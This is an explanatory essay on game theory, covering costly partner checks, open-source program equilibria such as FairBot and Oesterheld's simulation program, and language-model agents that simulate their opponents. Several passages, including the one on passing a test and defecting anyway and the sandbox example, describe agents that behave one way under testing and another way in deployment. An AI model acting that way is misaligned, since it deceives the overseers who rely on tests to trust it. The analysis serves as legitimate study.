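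Suppose agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some are straightforward maximizers, some are unconditional cooperators, and the rest are constrained maximizers who pay *k* points in every game to learn their partner's rule. Let *d* now be the share of straightforward maximizers and *b* the share of unconditional cooperators. An unconditional cooperator averages

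$$3(1-d)$$

An agent that checks does equally well against cooperators, gets 1 instead of 0 against straightforward maximizers, and pays the fee every time:

$$3(1-d) + d - k$$

So checking beats cooperating blindly only if *d* is greater than *k*. A straightforward maximizer gets 5 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from everyone else, which gives it an average of

$$1 + 4b$$

With a fee of 0.1 points, all three types earn 2.7 points if 10 percent of the population are straightforward maximizers, 42.5 percent are unconditional cooperators and 47.5 percent check their partners. This only illustrates how the payoffs can balance. Equal scores don't establish whether a population would reach this mixture or stay there.

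The unconditional cooperators in this example are free-riding, because they spend no points on checking but depend on the agents that do. If all of those agents stopped checking and cooperated with everyone, a straightforward maximizer would earn 4.6 points instead of 2.7. But no single agent has a reason to keep checking for the sake of the others. In a population where everybody checks, each agent earns 2.9, and one that stops checking earns 3. Once more than half of the population has stopped, a newcomer can earn more than 3 by exploiting them.

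The fee also lowers the scores of agents who never check their partners. If it doubles to 0.2, the scores are equal only when straightforward maximizers make up 20 percent of the population, and everyone's average falls to 2.4. Each 0.1-point increase in the fee lowers every agent's average by 0.3 points. The share of agents who check falls only from 47.5 to 45 percent when the fee doubles, so here too the fee mainly affects how much defection there is.

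An agent that has given up some of its payoff to learn its partner's rule could exploit unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does, and so end their free riding.

In *Reentrant phase transitions and defensive alliances in social dilemmas with informed strategies*, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) simulated how a population like this changes over time. They placed agents on a square grid of up to 4,000 by 4,000, where each agent played its four neighbors and tended to copy those who scored higher. Some agents were ordinary cooperators or defectors. Informed cooperators paid a fee to learn a partner's strategy and avoid being exploited, and informed defectors paid it to avoid the losses from mutual defection. In most of the simulations the fee was 0.3 points, while mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point. Before the fee, an informed cooperator got 0 against a defector,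 whereas two defectors who played each other both lost points. Checking was therefore more like an option to walk away than it is in the calculation above.

The informed cooperators always survived, and they kept defectors from wiping out the unconditional cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc call the unconditional cooperators "second-order free-riders" because they exploit the informed cooperators' vigilance rather than their cooperation. In a repeating cycle, unconditional cooperators displaced informed ones by saving the fee, defectors displaced unconditional cooperators, and informed cooperators displaced defectors. In most conditions, one of the two kinds of defector died out and the other three types coexisted.

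Because of this cycle, the share of defectors fell and the share of informed cooperators rose when Szolnoki and Perc raised the reward for exploiting a cooperator. A higher reward helps defectors at first, but informed cooperators do well where there are many defectors to displace. The agents met only their neighbors, so these results don't show that the same types would coexist in a population that mixes at random.

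Free-riding may do less harm if agents can share what they learn. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled groups that risk losing their savings unless enough members contribute to preventing a disaster. Members can pay to learn how many contributors the group needs. This information is about the group's target rather than a partner, but the problem of who should pay for it is similar. Fernández Domingos and colleagues measure its value as the highest price a member would accept, and prove that this never exceeds the cost of contributing. When buyers shared the information with their group, cooperation began at lower levels of risk. Once the risk was high enough for cooperation to begin, buyers earned more on average than members who waited for somebody else to buy, even though only the buyers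 paid. A free-rider in a group without a buyer learned nothing and defected.

### When people have to pay to check

In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment in which human participants could choose their partners. Each participant started with four neighbors in a network and played 15 periods of the Prisoner's Dilemma with all current neighbors. In every period, participants first chose whether to cooperate. They could then drop a neighbor or ask for a new one, and could pay to see what a prospective neighbor had chosen before accepting the connection. The fee was 0, 4 or 8 points per prospective neighbor. A fee of 4 was about half what a cooperator gained from playing another cooperator, and a fee of 8 was nearly all of it.

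| Fee | Participants cooperating in the final period | Cooperators' checks of prospective neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 80% | 95% |
| 4 | About 55% | Below 80% |
| 8 | About 35% | About 60% |

Cooperation started at just under 50 percent in all three conditions. It grew quickly when checking was free, more slowly at a fee of 4, and hardly at all at a fee of 8. At a fee of 4, some groups ended up mostly cooperative and others mostly defecting. Participants formed fewer connections as the fee rose, from about six neighbors each when checking was free to fewer than four at a fee of 8. Defectors did almost no checking when there was a fee, because they lost nothing by meeting another defector.

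A higher fee went with more defection, as in Alice's game. But the participants checked less often as the fee rose, whereas Alice checks equally often at every fee below $20,000. Her constant rate applies to players who have fully adjusted to each other, and the participants had only 15 periods to adjust. Free-riding may also have contributed, since a cooperator who didn't pay the fee bore only part of the harm from leaving defectors undetected. A designer who wants people to check each other probably shouldn't count on them to check as often when the fee rises, as they would in equilibrium.

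Information about other people's cooperation isn't always good for a group, even when it's free. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) ran a public-goods experiment, in which each person decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. They varied whether participants received information about the others' contributions by default and whether having it cost money. Almost everyone chose to have the information when it was free, and around a third had it when they had to pay. Cooperation broke down more slowly when the default was not to have the information, whether or not it cost money. The researchers trace this to participants' beliefs about the others' contributions. People who don't know that others are giving less may keep giving.

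### Cooperating without looking

An agent that checks can also lose its partner's trust. A colleague who agrees immediately to proofread a paper seems more dependable than one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this reaction with the envelope game in *Cooperate without looking*. The agent in their game checks its own temptation to defect, whereas Alice checks the partner's rule.

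In each round, the first player receives an envelope that contains the payoff she would get by defecting. This payoff is usually low but occasionally high. She may open the envelope or leave it closed, and then she cooperates or defects. The second player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, and decides whether to continue the relationship. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*. Cooperation benefits both players, but defection harms the second player so much that he would rather have no relationship than one with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation to defect is low.

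Let *a* be the first player's payoff from cooperating in one round. A relationship in which she always cooperates is then worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to her in total. If the second player leaves whenever she looks, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge \text{the average temptation}$$

If he doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, continued cooperation requires

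$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge \text{the highest temptation}$$

Suppose the first player earns 1 point per round from cooperation and there is an 80 percent chance of another round, so the relationship is worth 5 points to her. The temptation is 2 points in nine rounds out of ten and 10 in the other, an average of 2.8. If looking ends the relationship, she can expect at most 2.8 points from opening the envelope and defecting, so she leaves it closed and cooperates. If she could look without ending the relationship, she would defect as soon as she found a 10. Suppose the second player gains 1 point when she cooperates and loses 10 when she defects. He would then lose an average of 0.1 points per round with a partner who looks, so he is right to leave her even if she has cooperated every time so far.

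Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether players could arrive at this behavior without reasoning their way to it. They simulated two populations, one for each role, in which more successful strategies spread. For each of 50 values of *a*, they ran the simulation 10,000 times, starting each run with a random mix of strategies. The populations settled into one of three outcomes. In the first, first players always defected and second players nearly always left. In the second, first players cooperated without looking. In the third, some first players looked and some didn't, but all cooperated. Each outcome was stable under the same conditions that make the matching pair of strategies an equilibrium.

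The second player minds a partner's looking only in some relationships. A partner who values the relationship more than even the highest temptation will cooperate even after looking. The second player also has little reason to care if defection would hardly hurt him. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who might occasionally be able to cut you out of a deal. You needn't worry if this person calculates, because cutting you out would lose him a much more valuable partnership.

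One version of the game comes closer to checking a partner, because the first player can look to find out how likely the relationship is to continue, and so whether the other player will have a chance to repay her. If she looks, her cooperation may depend on what she learns. But none of this shows that a partner would resent a check on his own honesty, because an agent who wants to know whether you are honest may be quite ready to cooperate if you are.

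The two kinds of check also depend on opposite assumptions about secrecy. When Bobble instructs the AI, it must not know whether Alice will check, or it would have the AI defect whenever she wasn't going to. In the envelope game, the second player must be able to see whether the first player looks. Hoffman and colleagues assume that the first player can't look secretly, and they think this is realistic for people, who reveal that they're looking by hesitating or asking questions. An agent that could look secretly would avoid the social consequences of looking, but its partner would have no reason to believe that it hadn't looked.

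Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. The second measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both experiments, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

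Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first experiment online as part of a larger study. They planned for 1,306 participants who would decide whether to help someone, half of whom knew that an observer would learn whether they had checked the cost. The observers then decided how much money to entrust to a helper who had checked and to one who hadn't. The study again found that helpers who didn't check were more trustworthy, but it found only mixed evidence that observers trusted them more. The result for helpers did not extend to people who paid to punish someone for cheating.

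### What it costs to simulate an opponent

For language-model agents, the main burden of predicting a partner is the extra computation. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more text an agent generates when it simulates its opponent before every move, and how much this improves its results.

Their agents negotiated repeatedly with the same opponent. In one game, a seller whose costs were 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 had to agree on a price. In another, the agents exchanged resources that they valued differently. On its turn, the agent drafted several messages based on different strategies. It then simulated the rest of the negotiation for each draft, with a second language model playing the opponent using the record of earlier negotiations. The agent sent the message with the best simulated result.

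The table shows results for a Gemini model. Tokens are the small units of text that language models read and write, and the table gives token use relative to the same model without simulation. Reward gains are on the scale that Liu and colleagues use.

| Drafts simulated per turn | Token use | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times | 4.27 |
| 4 | 11 times | 12.13 |
| 6 | 22 times | 12.93 |
| 8 | 26 times | 11.60 |
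| 10 | 29 times | 12.73 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first four drafts. Going from four to ten used about 2.5 times as many tokens and raised the reward by 0.6, well within the variation between runs. By the rule that applied to Alice, an agent should add drafts only while their benefit outweighs the extra tokens, so this one should probably have stopped at about four. The best number depends on the model. A Llama model gained 8.82 with four drafts and 13.33 with six.

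Using the extra computation for ordinary reasoning was less effective. When a Qwen model played the buyer, thinking for longer lowered its reward slightly, by 0.42. Simulating the whole negotiation within a single long response raised the reward by 2.58, and using a separate model of the opponent raised it by 10.04. In the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied, agents understood what their partner wanted but often used this knowledge poorly. The agents here had less opportunity to make that mistake, because the simulated results determined which message they sent.

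The simulation's accuracy depends on how well it models the opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted reward is at most the sum of the errors in predicting each of the opponent's replies. If the opponent replies five times in a negotiation and the model's probabilities are off by no more than 2 percentage points each time, the predicted reward can be off by up to a tenth of the full scale.

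They also instructed the opponent model to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever it was uncertain. This makes sense in repeated bargaining, where it encourages the agent to try new offers and a failed attempt loses only one deal. The same instruction would be dangerous for a conditional cooperator in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent would tend to trust the partners it was least able to predict.

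The agent can run its simulations in parallel, so they add less delay than you would expect from the token count. In the basic method, the agent imagines itself negotiating in its ordinary way after the first message. It could instead imagine itself simulating the opponent again at every later turn, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of such levels, and Liu and colleagues mostly used only one. They also kept the opponent model simple by having it imitate the opponent's past behavior, without having to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, even when the opponent was running simulations too.

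## Circular predictions and tests that can be passed dishonestly

Simulation works well when only one side does it. Alice can run the AI in a sandbox because the AI doesn't have to simulate Alice to decide. But if two conditional cooperators each run a copy of the other before moving, neither can finish, because every simulation has to run another one inside it.

### Two programs that simulate each other

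The most obvious way to program a conditional cooperator is to have it run its partner's code, with its own code as the input, then cooperate if the partner cooperates in the simulation and defect if the partner defects. One simulation is enough against a program that always makes the same move.

Suppose both players submit this program. Call the two copies A and B.

1. A runs B to find out what B does against A.
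2. The simulated B runs A to find out what A does against B.
3. The simulated A runs another copy of B, which runs another copy of A, and so on.

Each simulation waits for an answer from the one inside it, and there is no innermost simulation to give the first answer. More information would not help, because the programs have complete information about each other, and a faster computer would only start more simulations. In practice the programs would run until they used up the computer's memory or somebody stopped them, so the result depends on how the game treats a program that never answers. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, suggests counting a failure to answer as a defection. Two agents that were ready to cooperate would then get 1 point each.

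The loop occurs only when both programs wait for each other. Oesterheld explained in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), that the copying program would work if one player had to submit it before the other chose a program. The second player would see that cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1, and could submit a program that simply cooperates.

### Rules that contradict each other

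A different problem arises when an imitator meets an agent that does the opposite of whatever its partner does. Suppose the imitator cooperates. The other agent then defects, so the imitator has to defect too. But then the other agent cooperates, so the imitator has to cooperate again. None of the four possible outcomes fits both rules, because the imitator's rule requires the two moves to match and the other agent's rule requires them to differ.

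If two agents each copy the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rules, and nothing in the rules selects between them. If two agents each do the opposite of the other, one must cooperate and the other defect, but the rules don't determine which one defects and gets the 5 points.

Doing the opposite of what one's partner will do is a foolish rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it means cooperating with defectors. But Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, points out that it succeeds in Chicken, where giving way is the better move only when the partner won't. He calls an agent with this rule a "Bully", because it is tough with soft partners but gives way to tough ones.

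Nigel Howard avoided these puzzles by arranging rules in levels, so that a rule could respond only to rules below it. Danielson put no such restriction on his agents, which he wrote in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. As a result, a straightforward program that imitates its partner and one that does the opposite of its partner are "incoherent" when they meet, meaning that they enter an endless loop and never move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the same will probably happen to two programs that each do the opposite, even though some outcomes fit both rules. The programs also need a way to reach such an outcome in a finite number of steps.

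Danielson's conditional cooperators had the same difficulty with their own copies, so his working programs only approximate the intended rules. Even the approximate constrained maximizer would loop with some partners. In the table of the four agents, the scores of 3 that conditional cooperators earn with each other come from these approximations, because Gauthier's and Danielson's verbal rules don't determine a score for those pairings.

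### Comparing code instead of running it

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 avoided the loop with a program that never runs its partner's code. It compares that code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Moshe Tennenholtz later called such a pair a program equilibrium.

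This program is fragile because a single extra space in one player's code makes both players defect. Players who haven't agreed on an exact text beforehand will almost never cooperate, however similar their intentions. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that all the reasoning about whom to trust would then have to happen before the game, outside the program.

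### Proof in place of simulation

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Some later papers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express claims about programs once their code is translated into numbers.

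You can prove what a program does without running it, just as you can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even without adding every pair. FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its partner will cooperate, so nobody can exploit it as long as only true statements can be proved from the axioms.

FairBot cooperates with its own copy, but this is much less obvious. Each program needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev gave the first proof that both programs cooperate, using a theorem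 that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem is about statements of the form "if there is a proof of this claim, then the claim is true". Löb showed that even a reliable set of axioms can prove such a statement about its own proofs only when it can also prove the claim itself. For example, if the axioms could prove "if there is a proof that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1", they could also prove that 0 equals 1.

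FairBot's code provides a statement of this form about the claim that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If the claim has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so the claim will be true. This conditional follows from the axioms and FairBot's code alone. By Löb's theorem, the claim itself is therefore provable, so both copies find a proof and cooperate. Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

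In symbols, let □*P* mean that *P* has a proof, and let ⊢ mean that the axioms prove what follows. Löb's theorem is then

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

The argument also works for two versions of FairBot with different code. Let *A* be the claim that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the claim that the second cooperates with the first. The two programs' code gives □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. A proof of *A* and *B* together contains a proof of each, so

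$$\vdash \Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$$

and by Löb's theorem the axioms prove both *A* and *B*. The two players can even write their programs in different languages.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the infinite regress disappears. Logicians can construct a statement *S* that refers to itself and means "if *S* has a proof, then *P*". Suppose that *S* has a proof. We can verify that proof using the axioms, so we can also prove from them that *S* has a proof. Together with *S* itself, this gives a proof of *P*. We already know that if *P* has a proof then *P* is true, so *P* is true. We have now shown that if *S* has a proof then *P* is true, which is what *S* means. So we have proved *S*, and *P* follows. The whole proof takes a finite number of lines, and neither program has to run the other.

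The theorem can also make a bad prediction fulfill itself. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its partner will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program prove that they will both defect. Oesterheld points out in the interview with Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels in the logic, so the outcome depends on which one the program tries to prove.

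Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later proposed a variant that is easier to understand. It searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its partner will too. When it meets its copy, both halves of this statement are equivalent, so a proof is easy to find without Löb's theorem.

### Limits on the length of proofs

No program can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof, so a FairBot that searches without limit might never stop. Critch therefore limits its search to proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, FairBot defects against everyone, including unconditional cooperators. FairBot cooperates with copies of itself when *k* is large enough, but proving this requires a new version of Löb's theorem because FairBot responds only to proofs within the limit.

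Let □ₖ*P* mean that *P* has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be the claim that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate. FairBot's code gives

$$\vdash \text{for every } k,\ \Box_k\, p(k) \to p(k)$$

and Critch proves that there is then some threshold above which *p*(*k*) is always true and has a proof. Roughly, this works because one general argument covers every value of *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing that number down, and the number of digits grows much more slowly than the limit itself. The two programs don't need the same limit, as long as both are above the threshold and each allows for longer proofs when its partner has longer code.

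FairBot is still impractical despite the theorem, because an exhaustive search has to consider every possible text up to the length limit, and each additional character multiplies the number of texts. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about what many such programs do against each other, because running the searches would take far too long. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a partner such as a large neural network.

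A short limit causes only one of the two errors in Gauthier's calculation. FairBot will defect against some partners who would have cooperated, which lowers *p*, but it will never cooperate with an exploiter, so *q* stays at zero.

Even with a generous limit on proof length, FairBot may be unable to prove that a partner will cooperate if the partner cooperates only because its own search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its partner is one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot, this search fails and the program cooperates. But to prove that the program will cooperate, FairBot has to prove that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than any the search checked.

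To see why, suppose a program searches for a proof, within the limit *k*, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. The search must therefore fail, and the program defects. If the axioms could always prove within the same limit what a program does after its search fails, they could prove that this one defects. But then the search would find that proof, and we have just shown that it must fail.

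In Duclaux and colleagues' example, whether FairBot can find the proof it needs depends on an open problem about how long certain proofs must be. If FairBot can't find it, it defects and gets 5 points while its partner gets 0. This would be the kind of accidental exploitation that Franssen added to Gauthier's calculation, except that neither program has made a mistake.

Danielson's reciprocal cooperator has the same problem, because it also has to prove that its partner would defect in return for defection. If the partner is FairBot, this second check requires a proof that FairBot will find no proof that a constant defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove this without assuming that its own axioms are consistent, so Barasz and colleagues add that assumption to the axioms for the second check. The resulting program, PrudentBot, cooperates with its copies and with FairBot and defects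 against unconditional cooperators. But when proofs have a maximum length, the stronger axioms aren't enough, because the second check also needs a higher limit, and it is still unclear how much higher.

### Cooperating outright with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, kept simulation but gave it a way to end. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner's program would act against it and copies that action.

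Suppose two copies of this program meet. The first happens not to cooperate outright, so it simulates the second. The simulated second program doesn't cooperate outright either, so it simulates the first. This time, the simulated first program does cooperate outright. The simulated second program copies that answer, and so does the original first program. A longer chain gives the same result, because it can only end with a program that cooperates outright, and every other program copies that answer. Two copies therefore always cooperate, even if ε is very small.

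The chance that a program's chain reaches at least *n* simulations is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the chance of an endless loop is zero. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.1, this is 9, and a chain of 50 or more occurs in only about one game in 200. Only one of the two programs has to be able to stop in this way. The simple copying program, which loops against its own copy, always finishes when it meets Oesterheld's.

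Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In this comparison, the innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last.

The outright cooperation doesn't depend on what the partner will do, so a partner that always defects can exploit it. With the payoffs used so far, Oesterheld's program averages 1 − ε points against such a partner, and the partner averages 1 + 4ε.

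| Chance of cooperating outright | Average simulations against a copy | Points against a constant defector | The defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Making the leap less often loses fewer points to defectors but requires more computation against cooperators. In all three rows, the defector would have got 3 points by cooperating, but if a program makes the leap too often, partners can gain by defecting occasionally. Suppose a partner that used to cooperate every time starts defecting in 1 percent of games. It gains 2 points whenever it exploits a cooperator, or 0.02 points per game. But Oesterheld's program also copies the defections it finds in 1 percent of its simulations, and the partner loses 3 points each time, or 0.03 × (1 − ε) points per game. The partner therefore gains overall if ε is more than one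 third. In Oesterheld's own example, an exploiter gets only 4 points, so the gain is half as large and the partner gains overall only if ε is more than two thirds.

Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot. It either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that Oesterheld's program will. So if there is such a proof, both programs cooperate, and Löb's theorem again implies that there is one. The program that compares code would defect against both.

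With three players, the method may never finish. Each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates the two others, so it starts 2 × (1 − ε) new simulations on average. If ε is 0.1, this average is 1.8, so simulations multiply faster than they end, and the process finishes only about one time in nine. Cooper and colleagues call the result a "hydra". A program could instead simulate just one of the other players, chosen at random, but then it may be unable to work out whom to punish. If it sees the second player defect, that player may be an exploiter, or may only be punishing the third player for defecting.

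Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it simulates the other players after removing numbers from the start of the list, so every simulated program has a lower count than the program running it. The simulations can still branch, but no chain of them can be longer than the original count. Without a shared list, programs that compare code can sustain some outcomes that programs relying on simulation can't.

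### Passing a test and defecting anyway

These repairs ensure that a prediction finishes, but it can still fail to show what the partner will do, even if it is correct about everything it examined. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their partner's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about tests like this. In their model, each program receives some information about its partner, which could be the whole code, a set of test results or nothing at all. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other player's program observes. More exactly, let *T*(*x*) be the information that the partner receives about program *x*. For every program *x* the player might submit, every piece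 of information *m* it might receive, and every action *a*, there must be another program *y* such that

$$T(y) = T(x) \quad \text{and} \quad y \text{ plays } a \text{ when it receives } m$$

If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria (those in which neither player chooses its program at random) have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

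To prove this, suppose both programs cooperated in equilibrium. One player could switch to a program that looks the same to its partner but defects. The partner's program would receive the same information as before, so it would still cooperate, and the player who switched would get 5 points instead of 3. In any other game, a player could likewise switch to its best reply to the partner's action, so in equilibrium it must already be playing that reply. Conversely, players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their partner and make the equilibrium moves.

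Undetectable deviations by just one player rule out mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By the same argument, that player must defect in any pure equilibrium. The other player then gets 0 by cooperating, but can guarantee at least 1 with a program that always defects.

Suppose players can test a program before the game by running it against three known partners: an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector and a standard version of the constrained maximizer. An honest constrained maximizer cooperates with the first and third and defects against the second. A dishonest program can contain a list of the three test partners, make the same choices against them, and defect against everyone else. Both programs get the same test results, all of them accurate, so a partner that cooperates because of those results gets 3 points from the honest program and 0 from the dishonest one. If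 players expect dishonest programs, passing the tests no longer gives them a reason to cooperate with any program.

A player who could read the code would find the list. Oesterheld's program avoids the problem differently, by running its partner against the same opponent that the partner will face in the real game. The partner receives the same input both times, so it can't cooperate in the simulation while planning to defect afterwards. Alice's sandbox is reliable only if it also gives the partner the same input as the real game.

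Proofs don't help if they are about the wrong program. Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot to cases where it has only a list of possible partner programs and a probability for each. It cooperates if it can prove that enough of the likely ones would cooperate with it. But if this information is misleading, the actual partner may not be on the list. FairBot is then no longer protected from exploitation, as it is when it can read its partner's code, even if all its proofs are correct.

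The theorem's condition is demanding, because every program must have a double that looks the same but behaves differently. If each program reveals different information, as when players can read all the code, no player can deviate undetected. But even when the condition fails, two cooperating programs can't be an equilibrium if one of them has a double that defects.

Keeping the tests secret makes such doubles harder to write. Suppose the test partners are a random sample of the partners a program might really meet, and the program can't tell which are tests. A program that defects against everybody fails the first test. A program that defects against one partner in twenty has about a 36 percent chance of passing 20 tests, but it can then exploit only about one in twenty of the partners who trust it.

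## Rules that invite exploitation once they are read

A dishonest program gains when its partner can't see what it will do, but an honest program can lose because its partner reads its rule correctly and finds that defecting has no consequences.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

The unconditional cooperator's rule is the easiest to exploit, because its move never depends on its partner. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with it anyway, while Danielson's reciprocal cooperator defects and takes the 5 points. Philipps compares the constrained maximizer to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only for customers who bargain for it.

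How much the difference matters depends on who else is in the population. Suppose 60 percent are unconditional cooperators, 10 percent are straightforward maximizers, and 30 percent are conditional cooperators, all of the same kind. Agents meet at random and can read each other's decision rules without reducing their own payoffs.

| Agent | Average points if the conditional cooperators are constrained maximizers | Average points if they are reciprocal cooperators |
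|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Straightforward maximizers do best in the first population and reciprocal cooperators in the second. To see why, let *b* be the share of unconditional cooperators and *c* the share of conditional cooperators. A constrained maximizer's lead over a straightforward maximizer is

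$$2(c-b)$$

because it earns 2 points more when it meets a conditional cooperator and 2 points less when it meets an unconditional one. It stays ahead only while conditional cooperators outnumber unconditional ones. A reciprocal cooperator takes the same 5 points from unconditional cooperators as a straightforward maximizer does, so its lead is

$$2c$$

which is positive however many unconditional cooperators there are.

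### The "moral monster"

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster", and Danielson answered him in a chapter titled "A Moral Monster?". Danielson argued that Gauthier had promised to derive morality from self-interest, yet his constrained maximizer turns down 2 extra points whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator, without a self-interested reason for doing so.

Danielson also argued that sparing unconditional cooperators is bad for a society, because straightforward maximizers prey on them. Philipps illustrates this with a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will have nothing to eat. The two formulas support Danielson's argument. They also show that once the last straightforward maximizer has gone, constrained maximizers and unconditional cooperators earn the same, so the share of unconditional cooperators can slowly grow by chance until exploiting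 them is worthwhile again. The share can't grow this way among reciprocal cooperators, because there unconditional cooperators always earn less.

Philipps accepts that the reasoning is serious but thinks it fails as morality, and that this becomes obvious when real people replace the rabbits. By the same logic, a state could expel asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis would have nobody to attack. He finds a similar argument in Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which compares moneylenders to pikes that keep the carp around them alert. German liberals found this so persuasive that the criminal code of 1871 originally had no provision on usury, though that soon changed.

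Suppose a more scrupulous agent refused to deal with unconditional cooperators instead of exploiting them, so that each side got 1 point. This would also keep the number of unconditional cooperators down. But in the population above, such an agent would average 1.6 points, less than even the unconditional cooperators, and competition would soon eliminate it. Reciprocal cooperators can discourage unconditional cooperation and still survive only because they gain from exploiting it. Danielson's argument shows that their rule is stable and protects a population against straightforward maximizers, but it doesn't address the complaint that they treat unconditional cooperators exactly as a straightforward maximizer would.

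Exploiting unconditional cooperators may not be the best policy even for a selfish agent if others can read its rule. Duclaux and colleagues study a program called TitForTatBot, which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Despite its name, it ignores past moves. A constrained maximizer passes this test, and both sides get 3 points. A reciprocal cooperator fails it, so both defect and get 1. Compared with a constrained maximizer, a reciprocal cooperator gains 2 points from every unconditional cooperator it meets and loses 2 with every TitForTatBot. Its extra check therefore raises its score only if there are more unconditional cooperators than agents that defect against their exploiters.

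### Cooperators that exploit one another

Unconditional cooperators may not last long among agents that exploit them, and conditional cooperators will then mostly meet each other. Danielson (2002) studied these encounters in *Competition among cooperators*. The economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive evolutionary pressure, but they conjectured that fewer would survive once reciprocal strategies had to compete with one another.

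Danielson tested this conjecture with simulated agents in several games. He found that reciprocity is necessary for the best level of cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. In some simulations the agents raced for what he calls the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences changed in unstable cycles. When he built reciprocal mechanisms into the agents, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others. No single reciprocal rule survived everywhere. Danielson expects interactions based on reciprocity to be "complex, non-optimal, and resistant to change".

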